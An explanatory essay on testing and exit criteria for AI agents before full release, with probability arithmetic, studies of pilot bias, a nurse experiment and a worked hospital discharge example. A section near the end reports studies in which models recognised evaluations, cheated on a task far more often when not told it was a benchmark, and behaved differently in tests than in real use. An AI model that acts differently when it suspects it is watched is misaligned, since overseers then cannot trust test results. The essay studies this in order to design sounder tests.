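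The EU's AI Act sets a maximum length for some trials instead of a minimum. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. The developer needs an approved plan, the consent of the people affected, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more if the developer explains the need, so even the longest test covers each season only once. The Act does not regulate most other research and testing before sale, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The time limit also does not apply to a business that pilots an agent already on the market.

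These rules protect people from an unproven system, which is a good reason to keep a test short. They also steer tests towards willing participants and reversible decisions.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, extended real-world testing beyond the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A new *Article 60a* lets member states permit tests of AI in products covered by separate safety laws, such as cars and aircraft, under frameworks that the states adopt. The text that the Council of the EU (2026) published adds machinery to these products. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

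### Eight schemes compared

| Scheme | Duration | Measures and thresholds | Results by stratum | Load or abnormal operation | What leads to a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and Wellbrock | 25 days in shadow, 15 supervised | Quality, governance and effect on employees must be "acceptable" | Not required | Test of escalations and off switch | More autonomy needs stronger controls |
| Weber and Taneja | At least four windows of *N* outputs | Falling correction rate below a limit the company sets | By skill | Not required; poor results reduce authority | Each promotion, and each return after a demotion |
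| tianpan.co | Until every segment has enough cases | For example, 70% acceptance, then 95% approval | By user group and type of input | Realistic load | Each new stage |
| Qi and colleagues | No fixed period | No repeat of known failures; catastrophic events under, say, 0.1% | By scenario and level of risk | Simulated stress tests | Changes to the model, memory or tools |
| Vidra and colleagues | No fixed period | Success, delay, cost and tool failures, with limits set beforehand | By task type, difficulty and data sensitivity | Not required | Each new stage |
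| Kazemzadeh and Naderi | Several seasonal cycles of old data, where feasible | Forecast error, review time and data failures; no universal target | By product, region, stock and demand | Stress tests with missing data and stockouts | A retrained model |
| Singapore's framework | No fixed period | Agents work as expected and controls are effective | Left to the organisation | Whole workflows and several agents together | Gradual release by users or features |
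| EU AI Act, tests before sale | At most six months, plus six | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Left to the test plan | Left to the test plan | A substantial modification of the system |

A change in the software or its authority triggers most of the new tests in the last column. Lonkar would treat any version changed during a canary release as a new candidate. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put each new version of a simulated robot's skills through a sandbox, a shadow run and a controlled activation. The shadow run revealed 40 percent of the regressions that the sandbox missed, which supports repeating it for each new version. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme with five readiness levels, calls for a formal evaluation of high-risk agents that act within set limits without a person approving each step.

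A company could go from 50 agents to 1,000 without a new test and still satisfy most of these rules, as long as it kept the same software and permissions. But the number of agents per helper was central to the backlog in the San Francisco blackout.

### The chance of meeting a rare condition

Suppose a condition arises at random, on average λ times a year, and a trial lasts *t* years. Divide the trial into *n* very short intervals. The chance that the condition stays away in any one of them is 1 − λ*t*/*n*, and the chance that it stays away throughout is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*). The chance that the condition appears at least once is therefore:

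P = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

For a condition that arises once a year on average, λ is 1. A 90-day trial lasts 90/365 = 0.247 years, so the chance that the condition arises at least once during the trial is P = 1 − e^(−0.247) = 22 percent. For a 95 percent chance, e^(−*t*) must equal 0.05, so the trial would have to last *t* = ln 20, or about three years.

| How often the condition arises | 40 days | 90 days | 6 months | 12 months | Time needed for a 95% chance |
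|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 73% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 3 months |
| Four times a year | 35% | 63% | 86% | 98% | 9 months |
| Once a year | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 3 years |
| Once in five years | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15 years |

The 40-day column corresponds to the live part of Koch and Wellbrock's plan, and the six- and twelve-month columns to the limits in the EU's Article 60. A 90-day trial is likely to encounter problems that occur about once a month. It will probably miss those that occur about once a year, and a company would have to run a much longer trial to have a good chance of seeing them.

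Running the pilot at several sites can shorten the wait if the condition occurs independently at each one. Ten shops that each run the agent for 90 days provide 2.47 shop-years, and the chance that at least one of them has its yearly outage rises from 22 to 92 percent. This doesn't work if all ten rely on the same warehouse system, because they then share its outages.

The formula also doesn't fit conditions that follow the calendar. A trial in June and July, like the one in Greater Manchester, will almost certainly miss a winter wave of infections, while one that runs from December to March will almost certainly be affected by it. For these conditions, the starting date matters more than the length. A full year covers each of them once, but a single winter may be unusually mild, so Kazemzadeh and Naderi's request for several cycles is reasonable.

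### How an average hides a stratum

Even when the condition does appear, the criterion may not register it. Suppose 1 percent of refund requests are exceptions. Agent A fails all of them and 0.5 percent of the routine requests. Its overall error rate is:

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 1.495%, or about 1.5%

Suppose an exit criterion allows an error rate of up to 2 percent, and 100 of 10,000 requests are exceptions. Agent A fails all 100 exceptions and about 50 routine requests. Its error rate is about 1.5 percent, so it passes. Agent B handles every exception correctly but fails 2.1 percent of the routine requests. Its error rate is 0.99 × 2.1% = 2.08 percent, so it doesn't pass.

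On a day when the warehouse system is down and 20 percent of requests are exceptions, agent A's error rate rises to 20.4 percent, while agent B's falls to 1.7 percent. The criterion selected agent A, which has twelve times the error rate of agent B on that day. Agent A is slightly better on ordinary days, so the choice isn't absurd. Whether it is the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often such days come, and an overall error rate doesn't measure either.

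An agent can fail every case in a group and still pass if the group's share of all cases is smaller than the permitted error rate and the agent does well enough on the rest.

### What a clean record proves

Exit criteria could require good results on the exceptions themselves, but there are few of them to measure. If 1 percent of requests are exceptions, a trial of 2,000 requests contains about 20.

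Suppose the agent handles *n* exceptions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent handles 100 exceptions without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 3 percent. The true rate may well be much lower, but 100 exceptions are too few to rule out a rate just under 3 percent. After 20 exceptions without a failure, the limit is about 14 percent.

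The rule also gives the trial size a team needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1 percent of exceptions, the team must see it handle 300 exceptions without a failure. If exceptions are 1 percent of requests, that takes 30,000 requests. Qi and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example limit for catastrophic events. Showing that an agent meets this limit would take about 3,000 independent stress tests without a catastrophic event, which is feasible in a simulation but rarely in a pilot.

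Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Lonkar points out that several test cases from one user's session can make a result look more certain than it is. Kazemzadeh and Naderi likewise warn against treating their 420 test windows as 420 independent experiments, because the windows can overlap and the sales series can share the same shocks.

An outage is an extreme case. If 100 refund requests arrive while the warehouse system is down, the agent will probably treat most of them alike. Perhaps it notices the error message and holds every refund, or perhaps it misreads the message and refuses them all. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for the number of independent cases that *m* related ones are worth:

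effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same episode. If ρ is 0, the 100 requests count as 100 independent requests. If it is 0.1, they count as about nine, and if it is 0.5, as about two. If all the requests succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact equation still works. After one outage that the agent handled well, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of outages it would handle badly is 95 percent. The limit falls to 78 percent after two outages handled well and to 26 percent after ten, which would take a decade at one outage a year.

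This is somewhat too pessimistic, because engineers can read the log as well as count results. If the log shows that the agent recognised the error message and followed a sensible rule, they have reason to expect the same next time. But the next outage may produce no error message, or may return old data that look correct, and the first log contains no evidence of how the agent would respond in either case.

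### How pilots select their conditions

All these formulas assume that the trial samples the same conditions as full use, but pilots usually don't. Koch and Wellbrock give companies a score for choosing what to automate first, which rates each process from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. A total of 38 or more out of 45 marks a strong candidate for a pilot. A process gains points if it is easy to standardise, low in risk, easy to verify and acceptable to employees. In their example, an agent for customer requests must also escalate all complaints, price exceptions and special customers.

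A pilot chosen this way records routine work among willing colleagues. Suppose agent A fails every exception and 0.5 percent of routine cases. In a pilot department where 0.5 percent of cases are exceptions, its error rate is 1.0 percent. In the rest of the company, where 3 percent of cases are exceptions, its error rate is 3.5 percent.

Economists have measured this kind of selection in other fields. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) examines letters that the company Opower sent to American households to compare their energy use with their neighbours'. He had data from 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households, far better evidence than almost any AI pilot provides. Predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even with detailed data on the households. Electricity companies in more environmentally minded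 areas had adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also began with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save.

The results of each of those early trials were sound for its own site, but adding more volunteers of the same kind would not have corrected the prediction. The bias can also be unfavourable. A company that first tries its agent in its most troubled department could underestimate how well the agent would do elsewhere.

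Who runs a pilot can matter as much as where it runs. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, compared two versions of a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Pupils' test scores rose significantly when an international charity ran the programme, but didn't rise when the Kenyan government ran it with identical contracts. An AI pilot with engineers on call and project members who quietly repair the data resembles the charity's version. According to tianpan.co, AI pilots succeed partly because they are small enough for people to fix problems by hand, and because their users may have volunteered.

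Neither study concerned AI, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is for agents. A company could measure it by choosing its departments at random. Vidra and colleagues propose something similar for the last stage of a release, in which groups switch to the new system at different times and the team compares those that have switched with those that haven't. If the order is random, enthusiasm doesn't determine which groups switch first.

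### Leaving rare conditions to monitoring

Defenders of current practice can reply that an exit criterion only has to keep harm low while few people depend on the agent, and that monitoring can deal with rare conditions later. Waiting three years for an outage would deny customers a useful service, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. Drug regulators accept a similar compromise. A trial with 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that affects fewer than one in 1,000, so regulators collect reports after approval.

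This defence is largely right for the refund agent. A wrong payment costs about €30, a customer whose money doesn't arrive will soon complain, and engineers can send the requests back to the clerks. tianpan.co recommends that teams test the rollback beforehand and complete it within 60 seconds. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, the agent automatically loses authority if its correction rate rises too far.

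The defence is weaker when one condition affects many cases at once. Suppose outages come at random, once a year on average, and the canary release handles 5 percent of the traffic for 30 days. The chance of an outage during the canary release is 8 percent (1 − e^(−30/365)). Otherwise the first outage comes after full release and affects 20 times as many requests. Monitoring may detect it promptly, but much of the harm may already have happened. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were already stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out when the company suspended its service.

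Rollback has limits too. Lonkar notes that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo the agent's actions outside the system, such as sending money. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8 percent of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. Rollback also requires an old process to return to. Commonwealth Bank confirmed its job cuts within weeks of launching its voice bot, long before monitoring could have shown how calls vary over a year.

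Monitoring after release can also have the same faults as the exit criterion it is meant to back up. An overall error rate still hides the same small stratum of cases, and a containment rate still counts callers who gave up as successes. The law does not yet specify the details of monitoring either. The Digital Omnibus removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan on developers of high-risk systems. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Council of the EU's text describes this change as a gain in flexibility.

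An organisation that relies on this defence should therefore list the conditions that did not occur during its trial. For each one, it should keep the means to handle the first occurrence, unless it can create that condition in a test first. If the refund agent passed its trial without a warehouse system outage, the shop would keep a few clerks who know when to give a refund based on a photo, at least until the first outage.

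## Testing busy and irregular conditions on purpose

An organisation that can't wait years for a rare condition can try to produce it. Testers can stage an outage, replay an old one from saved data, or give people bad advice from an AI system and see whether they notice.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University did the last of these with nurses. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it for a wider audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each assessed ten past intensive-care patients. The researchers used four set-ups:

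- no AI;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's chart;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

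A loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured how well people told emergency patients apart from other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their worry at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a difference of three points. A 60 percent improvement widens the difference to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss reduces it to zero, and a 120 percent loss means the nurses worry slightly more about the patients who are not in danger.

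The algorithm did badly on some patients whom nurses without AI assessed easily. Nurses who saw its misleading predictions for these patients also assessed them wrongly. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted contradicted it. Rayo said the red bar displaying the prediction "swept everything else away", according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

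This is a problem for pilots that rely on a person to approve each of an agent's actions. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be on a ward, because 97 percent of the participants were students, and participants rated charts without having to look after anyone. The charts also covered only ten patients. With 462 participants, the researchers could measure reactions to those ten quite precisely, but the figures for the best and worst predictions probably depend on a few patients each.

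### Performance across a range of difficulty

The experiment is an example of joint activity testing, which the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge increases. An organisation would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose cases of varying difficulty, including some that the AI handles well, some that it handles poorly and some that it gets wrong.
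2. Have staff work through them with and without the AI.
3. Plot speed and accuracy against difficulty.
4. Find the point at which performance starts to collapse, and run more tests around it.

The researchers object to averages because frequent small gains can hide rare, severe losses. The midpoints of their reported ranges are a gain of 60 percent when the AI is right and a loss of 108 percent when it misleads. If we ignore the cases in between, a pilot in which the AI misleads staff on one case in ten has an average gain of 43 percent (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). If a faulty data feed raises the share of misleading predictions to four in ten, the average becomes a loss of 7 percent, which a team could not predict from the pilot's average alone.

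The laboratory hopes to use the graphs to anticipate untested conditions, and Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a description written for industry, lists this among the method's advantages. This is plausible where performance declines gradually, but a queue can seem normal until just before it saturates, so at least some tests have to go past the limit.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it is also slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. It needs people who can plan and analyse such studies. The laboratory is developing software and a simpler form of analysis to reduce the cost.

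### Agents in a disruption

Woods (2025) applied the argument to AI agents in a December slide presentation, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Woods recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation its model describes, but the actual situation is different. The more authority people delegate to the machine, the more damage the mismatch can do.

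His example of a disruption is the outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, when a single fault in one layer of infrastructure stopped critical services at many unrelated organisations. He wants tests to measure how well agents and people coordinate when an event interrupts their work, and how well they resume while some of its effects linger. Ordinary trials seldom examine how work resumes. When the warehouse system in the refund example comes back, for instance, somebody has to find out which refunds the agent held, which it paid and which customers have written twice.

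Woods also cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was even harder for the crew to recover. Pilots then sometimes had to take over late and all at once. An office agent could similarly work around missing data all afternoon and then hand a clerk 40 half-finished cases at five o'clock.

The evidence in these slides comes from aircraft and from the nurse experiment. It supports testing agents under disruption but gives no estimate of how often current agents would fail.

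### Observing the worst shifts

A team has to know which conditions cause trouble before it can stage them. For example, a group of three hospitals that discharges 200 patients a day might want an agent to handle the paperwork. The agent would draft a summary for the patient's family doctor, check the drug list, send prescriptions to the pharmacy and book follow-up appointments. A hospital doctor would sign the summary. A serious error would be a wrong drug or dose, a missing follow-up, or a summary sent to the wrong person.

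The team could start months before the trial:

1. Use the staff rota, discharge times and fault logs to find the shifts with the most discharges per nurse and the most computer trouble.
2. Send an observer to 12 of these shifts and to a few ordinary ones.
3. Note each departure from procedure, what led to it, and what the record shows afterwards.
4. Ask staff what else they do on bad days, without writing down names.
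5. Decide for each workaround whether the agent should follow it, ask a person, or refuse.

The observer might find that on Friday evenings patients go home before their last blood result is back. A nurse writes their names in a notebook and phones them on Monday if a result is worrying. The notebook isn't mentioned in the hospital records, so an agent that learned from those records would close these discharges and nobody would phone the patients.

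Choosing the worst shifts matters because workarounds can be far more common on some shifts than others, as they were in the Dutch evening rounds. Twelve shifts are enough to find the common workarounds. If staff use a workaround on one bad shift in five, the team has a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of seeing it at least once. The chance falls to 22 percent for a workaround that appears on one shift in 50, so the team should also ask staff about workarounds.

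### Reviewing more of the rare cases

During a 90-day shadow deployment, the agent would draft paperwork for about 18,000 discharges. Suppose reviewers have time to compare 1,000 of its drafts with what staff wrote for the same patients. A simple random sample would include only about 20 drafts for patients without a family doctor, who make up 2 percent of discharges. The team can instead review 300 of the 360 drafts for these patients, and more of the evening and weekend cases. The table gives invented results.

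| Stratum | Share of all discharges | Cases reviewed | Agent's serious errors | Staff's serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a family doctor, weekday daytime | 80% | 400 | 8 (2%) | 12 (3%) |
| Has a family doctor, evening or weekend | 18% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 21 (7%) |
| Has no family doctor | 2% | 300 | 60 (20%) | 24 (8%) |

The raw totals are misleading, because the team deliberately picked difficult cases. They give the agent 83 errors in 1,000 and the staff 57. To get the rates for all discharges, the team weights each stratum by its share:

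agent: 0.80 × 2% + 0.18 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.9%

staff: 0.80 × 3% + 0.18 × 7% + 0.02 × 8% = 3.8%

The agent is better overall but much worse for patients without a family doctor. With 300 of these cases, the margin of error on the agent's 20 percent rate is under five points either way, compared with about 18 if there had been only 20 cases. Oversampling them widens the margin on the overall rate only from about 1.0 to 1.2 points. But oversampling can't add cases of a condition that never occurred in the 90 days.

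### Replaying abnormal days

The group has probably had several computer outages, bed shortages and chaotic holiday weekends in recent years. If it kept enough data from those days, the team can replay them in a copy of the hospital's systems and run the agent there.

The hard part of replaying an outage is reconstructing what a person could have known at each moment. Staff often enter data after an outage ends, so the final record may contain results that nobody had until midnight. Engineers must therefore give the agent each item at the time it became available, and keep data feeds off for as long as they were down. People who worked that day can then judge the agent's decisions and point out what the record omits. Each replayed outage counts as one episode.

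Like a shadow log, a replay has no record of what would have happened next once the agent does something the staff did not do. If the agent asks the pharmacy a question that nobody asked at the time, someone has to invent the answer. Retired pharmacists or off-duty staff could do this, at least for the few messages that matter most.

AI developers already use a related method to make their safety tests realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes simulations in which a new model continues real user conversations with identifying details removed. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in ordinary use.

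### Inserting exceptions

When a condition has no past example, the team can write test cases itself, starting from the observer's list. It might take an old discharge case and remove the blood result, give two patients the same name, or make the laboratory feed return yesterday's data with today's date. Someone outside the development team should write some of the cases and keep them secret until the test.

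The Ohio State researchers say that no amount of testing before release covers every surprise. But many different causes have similar effects. A fire, a cyberattack and a burst pipe can all leave the agent with missing data, late data, old data that look current, too many requests, or nobody to answer a question. Testing each effect covers many causes the team never thought of, although it will still miss some combinations.

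By the rule of three, the agent must handle about 300 independent exceptions without a failure for the team to show that its failure rate is below 1 percent. Testing 300 versions of one missing blood result doesn't meet that requirement, because the versions are not independent. If the team writes ten versions of each of 30 exceptions and the agent handles them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is between 1 and 10 percent, depending on how similar the ten versions are.

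The nurse experiment suggests planting mistakes to test people as well. The software could change a dose in some of the agent's drafts and count how many the signing doctors correct, with results for busy evenings reported separately. It must block any planted mistake that a doctor misses, and doctors should know that these tests happen, but not when. Tests with invented patients should run in a copy of the system, because a fictitious discharge in the real one could lead someone to give away an occupied bed.

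### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may treat a staged exception differently if it recognises the staging. Leading models often recognise evaluations, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Testers can look for signs of this in an agent's written reasoning, but tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

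It is unclear how much recognising a test changes what agents do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a very tentative experiment that used a task that tempted models to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate hardly changed for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

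Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but explaining what the evaluation was testing substantially changed its performance. Correct and incorrect explanations changed it in opposite directions.

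Results from robot tasks are also mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test and 39 percent of the others. Overall, the paper found no systematic influence of such mentions on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right response might be to refuse, but it carried out the instruction.

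A hospital should therefore allow for the agent doing better or worse on staged exceptions than on real ones. It can base the staged exceptions on real discharges, avoid hints about what it is testing, and compare how the agent handles staged and natural exceptions of the same kind. If the agent stops correctly for 99 percent of staged missing results but only 90 percent of real ones, the hospital should use the 90 percent figure.

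Some suspicion that a scenario is a test may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. If a real outage looks just as odd to the agent as a staged one, the test is still representative. But the agent could then mistake a real emergency for a test, so the team should check that it responds properly even when it says it suspects one.

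### Rehearsing a surge

At full release, about 100 of the group's 200 daily discharges happen between 2 and 5 p.m. The agent normally escalates one in ten, or about three an hour. Two coordinators each take ten minutes per request, so together they can answer 12 an hour. If the laboratory system fails and the agent escalates 60 percent of discharges, 20 requests arrive each hour. After three hours, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one has a two-hour wait.

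A pilot on a few wards would never produce this queue, and the lesson of San Francisco's blackout is that the number of cases per helper has to match full service. The team can rehearse it in an afternoon:

1. Put two coordinators on duty, as planned for full release, while colleagues cover their normal work.
2. Send them 60 realistic escalations over three hours, with copies of old cases making up most of the number.
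3. Measure waiting times and check whether answers get worse as people hurry.
4. Check what the agent does while it waits, for example whether it holds the prescription and tells the ward about the delay.
5. End the simulated failure and see how long it takes to clear the queue.

The group needs at least four coordinators to keep up with 20 requests an hour. The two extra people could be on call instead of at the desk, but then the rehearsal should include calling them in.

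### Switching the agent off

Software engineers call deliberately breaking a running system "chaos engineering". Netflix popularized it in the early 2010s with a program that shut down some of its own servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. This is good evidence that a large company can run such tests on a live service. A hospital needs more precautions, because a patient waiting for drugs is harder to protect than someone watching a film.

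The group might run the first drill on one ward on a quiet morning, with extra clerks nearby and a named person who can end it. The agent stops for four hours, and staff do the paperwork themselves. The team counts completed discharges, errors and delays, and notes what people had forgotten or could no longer find. When the agent restarts, the team checks whether it accounts for what staff did in the meantime or sends the same prescriptions again. If the drill goes well, the next one is on a busier shift.

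A drill may delay care for some real patients. The group should weigh this against an unplanned failure on a Friday evening with nobody standing by, which is likely to happen eventually. The group also has to repeat the drills, because staff who joined after the release may never have done the paperwork by hand.

### Exit criteria for the discharge agent

The criteria below combine these methods. The thresholds are invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own based on the harm each error could do.

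| Step | Evidence required | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test to shadow deployment | Replay of ten abnormal days, including four computer outages | The agent completes no discharge with essential information missing, and it finishes all interrupted discharges correctly |
| Shadow deployment to pilot | 1,000 paired reviews in three strata | In each stratum to be released, the data rule out the agent being more than two points worse than staff |
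| Shadow deployment to pilot | 300 inserted exceptions of 30 kinds | No serious error |
| Pilot to full release | 60 planted errors on busy evenings | Doctors correct at least 54 |
| Pilot to full release | Surge rehearsal with 60 escalations in three hours | Coordinators answer every urgent request within 15 minutes |
| Pilot to full release | Two switch-off drills, one on a busy shift | Wards complete at least 80 percent of their usual discharges, with no more serious errors than usual |

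Based on the results in the review table, the agent would pass the second criterion in two strata. The 95 percent upper limit on how much worse the agent could be than staff is about 0.8 points for weekday daytime and 1.2 points for evenings and weekends. The agent would fail for patients without a family doctor, so staff would keep handling those patients.

The group would release the agent only for tested conditions. Separate software should enforce this limit, because an agent working from old data may have no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a monitor could check the laboratory feed and pass new discharges to clerks whenever the feed failed in a way the team had not tested.

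The group also needs rules for pulling back:

- After one serious error that reaches a patient, a person checks every discharge in that stratum until the team has found the cause.
- If urgent requests wait more than 15 minutes, the agent takes no new discharges until the queue clears.
- If doctors correct fewer than 54 of 60 planted errors in a later check, the group reduces the number of drafts each doctor has to sign.

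The group would repeat the replays and inserted exceptions for each new model version. It would repeat the surge rehearsal if the number of discharges per coordinator rose by a quarter or another hospital joined, even if the software had not changed. It would repeat the switch-off drill every year and whenever it cut the number of clerks.

### Cost and delay

A rough estimate of the staff time for the first round of tests is:

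| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Observing shifts and listing workarounds | 120 |
| Reviewing 1,000 pairs of documents, at 20 minutes each | 330 |
| Preparing and scoring the replays | 160 |
| Writing and scoring exceptions | 110 |
| Surge rehearsals | 90 |
| Switch-off drills | 80 |
| Total | 890 |

If the agent saves ten minutes on each of 73,000 discharges a year, it saves about 12,000 hours, and the tests take around 7 percent of the hours saved in the first year. A small hospital with 2,000 discharges a year would save only about 330 hours, so the same tests would take more hours than the agent saves in two and a half years. Small hospitals would have to share replays and exceptions, or get them from the supplier, and do only the observation and drills themselves.

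Delaying deployment to run these tests can cause more errors than the tests prevent. In the example, the agent makes serious errors in 2.9 percent of discharges and staff in 3.8 percent. With 6,000 discharges a month, each month of delay leads to about 55 additional errors. Suppose a major outage occurs on one day a year, and the agent would mishandle all 200 discharges that day while staff would mishandle 20. The agent's lower error rate the rest of the time would offset those 180 extra errors in a little over three months, so holding it back for half a year just to prepare for that day would do more harm than good.

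This is a strong objection to testing everything before releasing anything, but it doesn't apply to a release limited to tested conditions. If the group starts with the two strata where the agent does better than staff, it avoids about 70 errors a month, compared with 55 if it releases the agent for everyone. Clerks can take over during outages while the team finishes the replays.

The calculation gives every error the same weight, but 55 errors spread over a month are easier to catch than 180 in one afternoon, when the same few pharmacists and family doctors would have to notice them all.
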